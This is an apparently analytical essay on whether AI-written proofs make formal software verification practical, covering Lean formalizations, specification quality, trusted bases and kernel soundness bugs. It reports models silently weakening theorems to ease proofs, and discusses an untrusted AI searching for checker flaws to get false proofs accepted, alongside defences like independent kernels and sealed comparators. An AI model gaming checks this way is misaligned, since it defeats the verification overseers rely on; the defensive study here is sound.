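The closest comparison with software is the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, since mathematicians already had a proof and the task was to write it out in full for Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude did this largely autonomously in 11 days, writing 13 million lines and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the run used about six billion output tokens, which would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been working towards the same goal on a five-year, £1 million grant.

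The ability to sustain a very long proof carries over directly to software verification. Verifying a kernel takes many lemmas, most of them more routine than those in number theory, and an AI system that can organise 29,500 theorems should be able to organise those too. Anthropic needed two attempts to organise that many theorems. In the first, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together. Vero's agents had a milder form of the same problem, as they proved specifications one at a time without building a common library.

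Software has much less to build on than mathematics does. Proofs in Lean usually start from Mathlib, a library of more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, according to Lean FRO. Even with Mathlib, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, needs over 10,000 lines of additional definitions, according to Xena.

Software verification lacks formal descriptions of programming languages, processors and operating systems. Solidus cannot yet compile Solidity, a widely used language for blockchain programs, partly because nobody had formally defined what Solidity programs mean. The developers of Solidus have now written a definition, which they expect to have gaps.

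The xv6 proof and the proofs about the 123 libraries are for RISC-V, a processor design that is relatively simple to model. Most laptops and servers have other processors, and the same C code compiles to different machine code on those, which these proofs do not cover. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the two security companies believe is the first published proof that covers a complete Linux program of a common type on x86, the usual design in PCs. They combined frontier models with expert guidance. Once somebody has built a good model of x86, other projects can reuse it, so this gap should shrink.

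### Repairing proofs when the code changes

Unlike Fermat's Last Theorem, a software library may change every day. Suppose a programmer replaces insertion sort with merge sort, a faster method that sorts two halves of a list and then merges them. The specification stays the same, but the lemma about inserting an item is now useless, and somebody has to prove that merging two ordered lists gives an ordered list.

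A smaller edit can also break a proof. If the programmer changes insertion sort to put an item after any equal ones instead of before them, the insertion lemma is still true. But a Lean proof that follows the old comparison no longer matches the code, and a person or a model has to adjust a few lines.

After a small edit, a solver may find a new proof without help because it searches again, but it may also fail because of the proof instability that troubled Z3's users. When a Lean proof breaks, Lean shows which step failed, so a language model can start there. Microsoft's engineers keep changing their SymCrypt library to make it faster on particular processors, and Lean FRO reports that the proofs adapt to the rewrites.

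Changing a basic definition is harder. The CertiRocq researcher later asked models to extend the finished proof to a stronger property and a more complex language. They did both, though the work was sometimes frustrating, and GPT-5.4 did considerably better than Claude. Fiducia's *Claude vs student Rocq proof* describes Claude's failed attempt in April 2026 to move a proof from one definition to another. The lemmas connecting the two definitions kept breaking, and five were still unproved after four days, more than 3,000 attempts at compiling and about $3,000. Claude had written roughly 1,000 lines of supporting proof, at about $3 per line, compared with 2 cents per line for the Fermat proof.

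Proofs about compiled code are especially exposed to change, because a new version of the compiler can alter the machine code even if nobody edits the program. Writing a new proof after every change can be expensive. If, to use invented figures, a new proof costs $5,000 in computing and a project accepts 20 changes a week, the total is $5.2 million a year. If repairing the old proof costs 1% as much as writing a new one, the total falls to $52,000. *Pre-QED* lists cheaper proof generation, and the reuse of proofs for components that several programs share, among the advances needed to make verification as routine as fuzzing.

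Checking proofs also takes computing power. According to the Xena post, compiling the Fermat proof failed for lack of memory and succeeded only on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This is a minor inconvenience for a theorem, but a software team would have to keep such a machine running.

The CertiRocq researcher warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Ye and colleagues guard against this by copying only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a fresh version of the repository with the original specifications. A team that lets agents maintain its proofs could do the same.

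### Kleppmann's "next few years", one year on

In December 2025, Kleppmann could easily imagine models writing proofs without a specialist's help within a few years. For part of the work, this now looks too cautious. Once someone has stated the property precisely and built a formal model of the machine, AI can write nearly all of the proof, at a length no team of people could match. But proving is not yet fully automated, since people guided most of the projects of 2026 and no agent completed more than 27 of Vero's 43 repositories. Stronger models have come out since that test, and given the past year's progress, it would be surprising if the remaining 16 stayed unfinished for long.

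Few practitioners expected this so soon. The CertiRocq researcher says the field has reached a point that "most of us working in the field could not have anticipated". Only months earlier, the same researcher doubted that models would ever handle complex proofs. Dodds described proofs as "close" in 2024, but when he tried Claude Code in September 2025, he told Galois's readers that it still needed a "project manager".

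Some AI-safety proponents predicted the pace more accurately. Goldhaber and Omohundro forecast PhD-level theorem proving by August 2026, and Anthropic dates the checked version of its Fermat proof to that month. Dalrymple, by contrast, underestimated the models of 2025. Practitioners had warned that proofs were only part of the job, and they were more accurate than Goldhaber and Omohundro about how quickly AI could turn requirements into verified software. DeepMind's agents needed four weeks for one part of Signal's library, and experts had to tell them what to prove.

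## Whether specifications can be produced for ordinary software

However easy proofs become to produce, a prover still needs a statement to prove, so verification can spread only to software for which specifications can be written. Kleppmann and de Moura expect AI to help people write specifications for far more software than before, while Dodds doubts that anyone can write them for most software.

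### What cheaper proofs do to the total cost

When proof search at Amazon became a thousand times faster, a project that had spent 80% of its time on proof sped up only about fivefold, because the specification took as long as before. The same limit applies to costs. If verifying a hypothetical program costs $800,000 for the proof and $200,000 for the specification, making proofs a hundred times cheaper reduces the proof to $8,000, but the specification still costs $200,000.

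The result depends heavily on how the original $1 million divides:

| Proof's share of the cost | Total after proofs become a hundred times cheaper | The total falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $505,000 | 2 |
| 80% | $208,000 | 4.8 |
| 95% | $59,500 | 17 |
| 99% | $19,900 | 50 |

Kleppmann thinks writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, so he would presumably put most projects near the bottom of the table. On Dodds's account, a browser does not belong in the table at all, because its specification could not be produced at any price.

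In the 80% case, making the specification four times cheaper would save $150,000, while making proofs another hundred times cheaper would save less than $8,000. Once proofs are this cheap, nearly all further savings have to come from specifications, and researchers and companies are trying several ways to produce them more cheaply.

### Simple programs and small languages

De Moura suggested using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification of a fast one. The idea also works for some programs that aren't pure algorithms, if an engineer reduces them to what their users care about. Computer Things' *What is a "Specification"?* (2021) gives the example of saving something to a database. Real code may need eleven steps for this, including validation, logging and generating a query. The simplified version has one step, which updates a variable that stands for the database. Engineers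 can check that this version does what users need, then use it as the specification of the real code.

In the same issue, Wayne warned that linking the two versions took custom work for every project and pair of languages. Tolmach and Klaus suggest that if the simple version can run, it is easier to feed both programs the same random inputs and compare the results, as AWS does with Cedar. This finds differences but doesn't prove that there are none.

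The simple version can also replace the program. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), a survey of the problem by Microsoft researcher Shuvendu Lahiri, describes one such system, 3DGen. AI agents read the ordinary-language standard for a network protocol and describe its message format in a small, purpose-built language. A verified tool then generates a parser in C or Rust from that description, so the parser must match it. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 standard formats, including some used in DNS and QUIC, which carry a large part of internet traffic.

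That is good evidence about protocols with a standard everybody already accepts. Galois had no such agreement when it tried to specify PDF.

### Properties that fall short of a full specification

Even Dodds counts memory safety as a simple specification. One definition serves every program in a programming language, so specification adds almost no work per program, and making proofs easier reduces the total work almost proportionally. This helps explain how Anthropic could cover 123 libraries at once, since its proofs reused existing test harnesses.

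Properties particular to one program take more thought. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue shared by several threads. An engineer first has to decide whether to prove that the queue is memory-safe, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that threads never get stuck. The engineer also has to say whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations no other thread can interrupt. A model can list these choices, but some of the answers depend on how the rest of the product will use the queue.

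Lahiri ranks specifications by how much they cover, with tests at the weak end. A test might require that the largest number in 1, 3, 2 is 3, but as Wayne's newsletter points out, a program that returns the greatest distance from zero also passes. That program would give 5 for the list −5, 3. A postcondition, which states what must be true of the output for any input, rules this out. In one experiment that Lahiri cites, language models wrote postconditions from descriptions of what Java methods should do. Engineers checked these by running the code, without any proof, and caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection. That is far too few for a guarantee, but quite useful as an addition to ordinary testing that takes little effort. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

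### Translating what people ask for

Most software starts from a request in ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that appears more than once. Both are reasonable, and only the user knows which is right. Lahiri calls the task of turning such requests into checkable statements "intent formalization", and considers checking those statements its main bottleneck.

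His group shows users examples instead of logic. Its system, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they behave differently. If the request is for the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might show the user the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 with the result 2, 2, and the user says whether that result is right. A user who says no has decided that the result should contain no repeats, and TiCoder discards the programs that keep them. In a study with 15 professional developers, the proportion of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

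The study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also shows the user a question only where its candidates differ, so a misreading shared by every candidate never prompts a question.

In May 2026, AWS applied a similar idea to whole requirements documents in its AI coding tool, Kiro. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model first rewrites vague requirements. Kiro then compares several logical translations of each one, as Cook proposes for agents' rules. If most of the translations have one of two meanings, Kiro asks the user to choose between them. If the translations differ widely, someone has to rewrite the requirement.

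Next, a solver looks for contradictions and gaps across the whole document. Kiro's example is a system for handling orders, with five rules:

```
R1:  order submitted, item in stock       ->  fulfil it
R2:  order submitted, item out of stock   ->  put it on backorder
R3:  in every case                        ->  put nothing on backorder
R4:  order cancelled                      ->  refund it
R5:  order cancelled and refunded         ->  do not fulfil it
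```

A careful reader would notice that R2 and R3 clash. The clash between R1 and R5 is easier to miss because it arises only when a customer resubmits a cancelled order and the item is in stock. Kiro turns each finding into a question with two answers, one of which leaves the requirement unchanged. It also shows users surprising behaviour that their rules allow or forbid, so they can confirm it.

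Kiro defines defects broadly. It looks for ambiguity, contradictions, missing cases and the wrong level of detail, which includes naming a technical solution instead of a result. In its worked example, a feature for deleting a property from a landlord's account, it rewrites three of the five requirements, a defect rate of 60%. Two of the three defects matter, because one requirement was to remove the record and the other was to keep it for audits. The third requirement described an error correctly but began with "when" where Kiro's template calls for "if". A defect rate that counts both kinds is a poor measure of how many wrong programs the tool would prevent.

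Kiro gives no figures for how many of its questions are useful. It attributes some false alarms to facts so obvious to people in a field that they never write them down, such as that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it. Without that fact, the solver may report a contradiction in a situation that cannot happen. Users may also let another language model answer the questions, which is convenient but removes the only person who knows the right answer from the process.

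People may not be very good at this job either. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Ferrari, 2026), 34 participants looked for faults in written requirements with and without help from a language model. With help, they were less accurate and no faster. The participants were novices, and their assistant, unlike Kiro's, did not prompt them with precise questions, so the result is a reason for caution about tools like Kiro but doesn't settle whether they help.

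Requirements also change. *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?* (Eisele, 2026) describes a Java developer's experiment in which a limit in the design of a shopping cart changed from 30 to 90 days. Every old test still passed because nobody had updated the tests to reflect the new decision.

### How often the translations are wrong

The most direct test of translation comes from Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*. They gave AI agents 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and asked for specifications in Verus, the verification tool for Rust. One of their illustrations is a function that finds the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number isn't there. They show four ways to get the specification wrong:

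| Mistake in the specification | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It covers only lists without repeated numbers | A program that fails on repeats can pass |
| It accepts any position of the number | A program that returns the wrong position can pass |
| It covers unsorted lists too | A correct program fails |
| It does not allow −1 | A correct program fails |

Agarwal and colleagues graded the agents by running each specification on tests from the site, including inputs that competitors wrote to make one another's programs fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 21% and 26% for three open-weight models. These tests can miss mistakes, so the true success rates are probably somewhat lower.

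Writing specifications was harder for GPT-5.3-Codex than writing programs. When asked for a Python program instead, it solved 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. When it reviewed its own work, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

For at least 86% of the contest problems, one or more of the six models wrote a specification that passed every test. Ordinary software should be harder, because most customers' requirements are much less precise than those in contest problems. But stronger models have replaced all six since the spring, and each agent had only $2.50 to spend on a problem.

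A specification can also be wrong in a way that makes any proof worthless. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case from a study of mathematical translation, in which researchers gave a specialised model the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's Lean translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and Lean can prove anything from an impossible assumption, including that 3ˣ⁺² = 51. Tolmach and Klaus cite another study in which 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

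Models also write specifications that are too strict. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write test suites for programming tasks. The suites accepted only 19–42% of correct solutions, because the models had invented requirements that were not in the tasks. The models had to answer in one attempt without reasoning first, which few people would choose for serious work. The researchers found that discarding any suite that rejects a program already known to be correct is a simple remedy.

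### Recovering specifications from existing code

Old software often has no up-to-date requirements to translate, but a model can read the code and write down what it does, including any bugs.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, show how this happens even in a correct program. The program counts the cells in a diamond shape of size n with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification containing the same formula. The solver proved this immediately, but it would have proved a wrong formula just as quickly. When the model was also given the problem statement, it defined the count independently, by how many cells each larger diamond adds. This specification is better because it could expose a mistake in the formula, but the solver could not prove that the two agree. Judging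 specifications by how many verify therefore tends to favor those that copy the code.

They then gave three models 903 faulty programs, each with a description of what it should do, and asked for specifications without mentioning that the code was wrong. A good specification should make verification fail. Each model wrote a specification that matched the description and exposed the fault for only about a quarter of the programs. The faulty program passed verification in 185 of the 2,709 attempts (7%). In 111 of those, the model had written the bug into the specification, and in the other 74 the specification was too weak to detect it.

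Users could learn almost nothing from a failed verification, because even when the models were given the same information about correct programs, they wrote specifications that failed to verify more than 80% of the time. Letting the models repair their specifications helped overall, though GPT-5.5 did best after one round of repairs and then got worse. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode, so current agents would very likely do better.

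Two studies looked only at specifications that had passed verification, and found that many were still poor:

- Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, examined 7,081 of them for Rust programs. Only 42.3% passed every check of their meaning. Many of the others failed only because the solver could not prove them equivalent to a reference, which does not show that they were wrong. But 23.6% failed on concrete inputs and outputs.
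- Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, examined 14,936 for Java methods, including some from older tools that don't use language models. In 22.7%, nothing at all constrained the result. Only 35.6% both accepted most correct results and rejected most wrong ones.

One of the Rust examples is a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. Its specification required a list of the right length, but not that the list come from the collection. If the shortest list had one item, the specification would have allowed any one-item list, such as one containing only 9. Only about 1.5% of specifications in the Rust study were completely empty. In the Java study, a third of the specifications from two prompting methods had no postcondition, compared with 2.6% from another method, so emptiness seems to depend more on how people use the models than on what the models can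 do. The Rust study used mostly older models, such as GPT-4o.

Human experts make the same kinds of mistake. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for finding the shared elements of two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and no element to appear twice. It did not require every shared element to be in the result, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automated test found the gap. Wang, Jiang and colleagues picked out 61 suspicious specifications from the reference answers they had used to grade the models, and judged 36 probably defective after review.

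The tests that expose these errors can also help prevent them. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote good postconditions for a Dafny method in some attempts and bad ones in others. The code verified every time, but a few test cases showed which postconditions were wrong. When Misu and colleagues let coding agents, including Claude Code, run such tests while working, the agents wrote better specifications, as measured by tests the agents had not seen.

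Recovering a specification from code is safest when the code is used only to describe the system and the requirements come from another source. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (November 2026) described AI-written TLA+ models of two widely used Raft libraries, which its engineers compared with the behaviour of the running software. Raft's inventors published what the protocol must guarantee, so a bug in a library does not change the requirements. A company's twenty-year-old billing system has no such independent source. But if the company only wants to move that system to a new language, it may need a specification that includes the old bugs.

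### Who expects specifications for what

The groups differ less about specifications in general than about how far along a scale they expect them to reach:

| What someone has to specify | Example | Who expects usable specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp components | Sorting, compression, cryptography | Everyone, including Dodds |
| Business rules | Who qualifies for a mortgage | Cook and his colleagues at Amazon |
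| Whole applications | A browser or an online shop | Kleppmann, at least implicitly; Lahiri in part |
| Harm in the physical world | No patient comes to harm because of an AI system | Tegmark, Omohundro and ARIA's first programme |

Most of the foundations on De Moura's list can be specified precisely. Distributed-systems engineers come close to this, because they pick out a few precise properties of systems too large to specify in full. Brooker works with whole applications but is usually content with English and good tests. Dodds would be persuaded by a formal definition of something like PDF if the makers of competing programs accepted it as settling which of them was wrong, and if it lasted through several new versions. Another verified compiler would not persuade him, since he already expects those.

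Business rules are promising specifications because companies have already written many of them down and lawyers have approved them. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala et al., 2026) gives the example of a lender's rule that a down payment below 20% rules out a conventional mortgage. A customer with $30,000 for a $350,000 house is putting down 8.6%, so a chatbot that says the customer qualifies is wrong. AWS also checks access policies for mistakes that don't depend on what the author intended, such as a permission that permits nothing.

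The translation remains the weak point. Buliani and colleagues write that over 99% of the answers their system marked valid in a benchmark were valid, but the figure is 94% based on the counts that An and colleagues published. Cook's position would be stronger if people who know a company's rules audited the approvals and found that errors became rarer as the models improved. If errors stayed as common, the likely cause would be the rules themselves, which better models can't fix.

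Lahiri is enthusiastic about the field but cautious about whole applications. He says that the results so far come mainly from small, self-contained functions, and asks what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline. He adds that most programming changes existing software, so a specification has to capture what should change and what should stay the same. A trial like TiCoder's on a large product, with professional developers and several months of changes, would test both his hopes and Kleppmann's. Tools for such a trial are beginning to appear. With GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a November 2026 prototype built with Microsoft Research, a team approves the intended behaviour before the coding starts. The kit then uses Verus to check the result, with tests where no proof is possible.

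De Moura and Kleppmann should become less confident if users of verified components kept finding serious faults that the specifications didn't cover, and if correcting a specification took as long as fixing the code would have. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI also need a model of the world, which studies of contest problems provide no evidence about. Useful evidence would come from a power grid or a clinical trial in which engineers stated the acceptable harm in advance, proved a limit on it, and then watched for years to see whether the limit held.

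## Whether a checked proof lets people stop reading the code

Kleppmann would not read AI-written code that came with a proof. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, makes the same case for machine reasoning in general. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but its proof is too long for most people to audit. If a kernel checks the proof, people only have to confirm that the Lean statement means what Fermat meant. Miranda says they need to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and can leave the rest to the machine.

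A proof about software depends on many assumptions. Its trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean, including the checker and its axioms, the definitions, the compiler and runtime, the hardware, and whatever the program runs alongside. If the checker or an axiom is wrong, the theorem may be false. Failures elsewhere in the trusted base usually leave the theorem true, but the software still misbehaves.

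### Why definitions need readers

The specification of the sorting function relies on a function called `count`. Suppose an AI system wrote that as well, and got it wrong:

```
for all positions i < j:   output[i] <= output[j]
for every number k:        count(k, output) = count(k, input)

where  count(k, list) = 0
```

The second line now holds for any output, so a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. Lean would accept the proof, and the theorem would be true. Someone who read only the top two lines would not notice the problem.

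A mistake in a proof can't do this kind of damage, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. But the kernel can't check whether a definition means what its author intended. So Dodds could not be certain of his Galois formalization without auditing the definitions, which he put at more than 60% of the Lean code. Ideally a formalization would rest on a few obviously correct core definitions, but he suspects most can't.

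The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, warns that a theorem's name does not show what was proved. Anyone can define a complicated statement and call it the Riemann hypothesis, or change what Lean's arithmetic symbols mean. The guide therefore asks for an expert to confirm the statement, unless it is already in Mathlib, whose maintainers have checked it. Few statements about ordinary software have been checked that carefully.

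Even a word like "length" can be ambiguous. Leftpad is a small function that adds characters to the front of a text until it reaches a given length, and programmers have proved many versions of it correct. *breaking provably correct leftpad* describes testing some of these versions on a few simple inputs, and not all of them gave the right answers, which had been worked out by hand. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, so two programs with valid proofs may add different amounts of padding to "résumé".

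### The checker and its axioms

Wayne, in Computer Things, lists bugs in the prover among the ways verified code can go wrong, but only "for completeness", because they are much rarer than the others. That ranking was fair when few people were looking for prover bugs, but in the summer of 2026 people using AI models began to find them quickly.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a missing check. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developer had just fixed. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

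Three days before Kumar's proof appeared, Lean's developers had released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The notes for the August release, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list five soundness bugs, flaws that can let Lean accept a false theorem. Two of them could let a false theorem pass even the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs unless the user also ran an independent checker.

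These bugs are little reason to doubt proofs written in good faith. The Collatz proof had to bypass the part of Lean that normally prepares definitions for the kernel, because that part would have caught the error, and people are unlikely to bypass it by accident.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the placeholder for an unfinished proof. Engineers sometimes have good reason to add their own. Lean FRO describes Anneal, a Google team's tool for Rust code that uses operations Lean can't examine. Developers state what such an operation requires and guarantees, and Lean accepts those statements as axioms. If the operation doesn't behave as stated, the theorem still follows from the axioms, but the program may fail.

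Lean also lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which requires an extra axiom. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows the risk. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the company found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. This mismatch produced a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, so Lean appeared to accept a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel had no bug, and the list of axioms included the extra one. But anyone who looked only at the marks that Lean's editor puts beside a proved theorem would have missed the extra axiom.

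### What testing found in the verified zlib

A proof that avoids this shortcut doesn't depend on the compiler, but running the program still depends on both the compiler and the runtime, which manages memory and reads files. A researcher was able to see how much this matters in the Lean version of zlib, which Claude wrote and proved correct.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent tested a verified library. The theorems and documentation were removed first, in April 2026, so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent spent about 19 hours running 16 fuzzers, which, like OSS-Fuzz, test code by running it on many generated inputs. It also wrote 48 test files itself, modelled on known attacks on zlib. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it had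 found two bugs outside the proved part.

The more serious one was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime asked for n + 24 bytes of memory, the extra 24 being for its own records. The machine's arithmetic goes back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for the largest possible n came out like this:

```
(2^64 - 1) + 24  =  23     (after wrapping round)
```

The runtime set aside 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read far more into them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the overflow, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The round-trip theorem was still true because it concerns Lean's mathematical lists of bytes, which have no such limit.

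The other bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The code accepted a file's stated size without checking it, so a small file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

This is a good result for verification, but the absence of memory errors is due more to Lean than to the round-trip theorem. Lean's design prevents most such errors in any program written in it, proved or not, and the fuzzers were mainly looking for them. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about whether the theorem caught mistakes in the compression itself. The ordinary C library lacks Lean's protection against memory errors. In February, James (2026) reported in *zlib security audit by 7asecurity* that an audit of the library had found a high-severity memory overflow and an infinite loop.

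Similarly, researchers who tested CompCert in 2011 found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes but found some in its unverified front end.

Engineers can also shrink the trusted base. The proofs about xv6, Signal and Anthropic's 123 libraries cover compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. SampCert is a verified library that adds random noise to protect people's data. AWS uses a small custom program to convert SampCert's Lean code for use in the product, so it trusts that program instead of Lean's compiler.

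### Hardware and surroundings

Proofs about machine code rely on a description of the processor, and the processor may not match it. In 1994, owners of Intel's Pentium learned that it got some divisions slightly wrong. A program proved to compute averages correctly could still have printed a wrong one on that chip, because the proof assumed correct division. The description can also be wrong. Until August 2026, Lean had no logical model of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for most decimals. Its developers compared the new model with arithmetic on real hardware for a set of test cases. A proof about floating-point numbers covers every case in the model, but the evidence that the model matches the chip comes from testing.

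The best evidence about bugs outside verified code comes from before language models could write proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues read the code of three verified systems, including Microsoft's IronFleet, and tested them. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None of the bugs were in the verified protocols. Most were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a protocol to the network and the disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools.

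Suppose a proof assumes that a server can read back its saved log after a restart. If the power fails halfway through a write, and the unverified code that reads the log crashes on the incomplete entry, the server cannot restart, even though the protocol is still correct.

Anyone who read only the verified code in these systems would have missed all of those bugs. Proof had confined the mistakes to a smaller area, where review was still worthwhile.

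### How far the replies go

Lean's developers have responded to the kernel bugs by adding more kernels. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four extra checkers and a command that runs them all. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still undermine con-leche, so there is also a Rust version, con-ron, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. For both checkers to accept a bad proof, the same error would have to exist in both languages' tools.

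Claude wrote con-leche and its proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. This seems to conflict with de Moura's rule that whoever supplies the AI should not supply the verifier. But the original kernel, which remains in use alongside the new ones, checked the proof.

The number of checkers matters less than how different they are. Lean4lean, another of the four, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because its developer had copied that part of the design. Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, had 36 entries in late November, some of them variants of one another. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 of the site's invalid proofs, but nine other entries accepted at least one. Even a perfect score is limited evidence because, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) points out, soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never thought of the problem and so never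 wrote a test for it.

Another reply is to keep the top-level statement short and have a person write it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the tool comparator for this. A person writes the theorem in a separate file that the AI can't change. Comparator builds the AI's proof in a sealed environment, checks it with one or more kernels, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the file. This prevents an AI from proving something easier unnoticed, but it doesn't help if the person wrote the wrong theorem.

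How much reading this saves varies widely. The zlib theorem fits on a line and needs almost no definitions beyond the program itself. The seL4 specification has about 5,000 lines. People reviewed about 1% of the codebase for Google DeepMind's proof about Signal, but 1% of three million lines would be 30,000 lines.

Tests are useful alongside proofs because they run the real program on a real machine, along with everything the theorem leaves out. They found the zlib bugs and most likely would have caught the faulty `count`, since sorting 3, 1, 2 would have returned an empty list.

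Kleppmann and Brooker's comparison with a compiler's unread output fits the proof well, since nobody needs to read it, but fits the program less well. Source code determines almost everything the compiled program will do, whereas a specification determines only what somebody thought to write down. An AI can meet a specification for sorting with a program that takes a week to run, or one that also copies the list to a stranger's server. People can safely ignore the code only if they would accept any program that meets the specification, or if they use tests and other restrictions to rule out the ones they wouldn't accept.

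### Fewer bugs, or protection from the author

Proof is still worth using in practice despite these limits. If verification and testing reduce a hundred serious bugs to three, the team is much better off. It can stop reading the verified code, spend that time on the definitions and the surrounding unverified code, and fix the remaining bugs when they turn up.

A safety proponent who wants to use the work of an untrusted AI faces a harder problem, because the AI might search for those three bugs and exploit them. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI can prove a false theorem, but an AI may be able to get a particular checker to accept one, as happened with the Collatz proof. That proof got past two checkers at once, although Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence and cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Independent checkers give excellent protection against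 accidents, which rarely hit a flaw in every checker, but less against an author that can look for a flaw in each and combine them.

The difference is narrowing in practice because practitioners also let AI write their proofs. Lean's guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, though it says the full comparator procedure is necessary only for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". Xena also advises extra tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and said in November that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's collection of theorems.

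One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the AI-safety forum LessWrong, blamed Lean's weaknesses on a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty. He thought proof assistants were still much closer than other systems to withstanding a hostile author. The extra kernels and the sealed environment are the sort of effort he was asking for, and they make his view of the checker more plausible than it was before July. The definitions are harder to defend. He writes his top-level statements with as little help from AI as possible, which is sensible for a theorem of a few lines. For a power grid or a clinical trial, the definitions would include the whole world model, which ARIA expects AI to help write.

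## Whether ordinary teams would adopt cheap verification

Kleppmann expects culture to be the last obstacle to adoption, because people will take time to realise that verification has become practical. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods to programmers, doubts that knowing this would persuade most teams to adopt it, because he thinks they don't need proofs.

### Wayne's forecast

In July 2026, Gergely Orosz interviewed Wayne on his podcast, The Pragmatic Engineer, about whether AI will make formal verification mainstream. According to YouTube Summaries' written summary, *Formal methods, TLA+ and what AI can't specify* (2026), Wayne said AI was making formal methods more popular but not mainstream. He put the growth at "from maybe 0.1% to 0.3%" and called it huge. Among 30 million programmers, for example, that would be a rise from 30,000 to 90,000. The percentages are guesses, but at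 0.3%, more than 99% of programmers would still not use formal methods.

His main reason is that for real problems, just writing down what a program should do is very hard and seldom worth the trouble. Orosz's example was a program that finds the file with the most lines in a directory. Someone specifying it would have to decide what counts as the end of a line, what to do about unreadable files, and whether to follow links. A quick version that is right 99% of the time is almost always good enough.

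Wayne's *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* had made a similar argument: it is much easier to get software from 90% to 99% correct than from 99% to 100%. He cited Cleanroom, a method that relies on thorough documentation and code review. Teams that use it properly ship fewer than one bug per thousand lines, without proofs or even unit tests, and take no longer than other teams. He wrote this in 2019, when proofs were very slow, so his comparison of effort is out of date, but the file program is still hard to specify.

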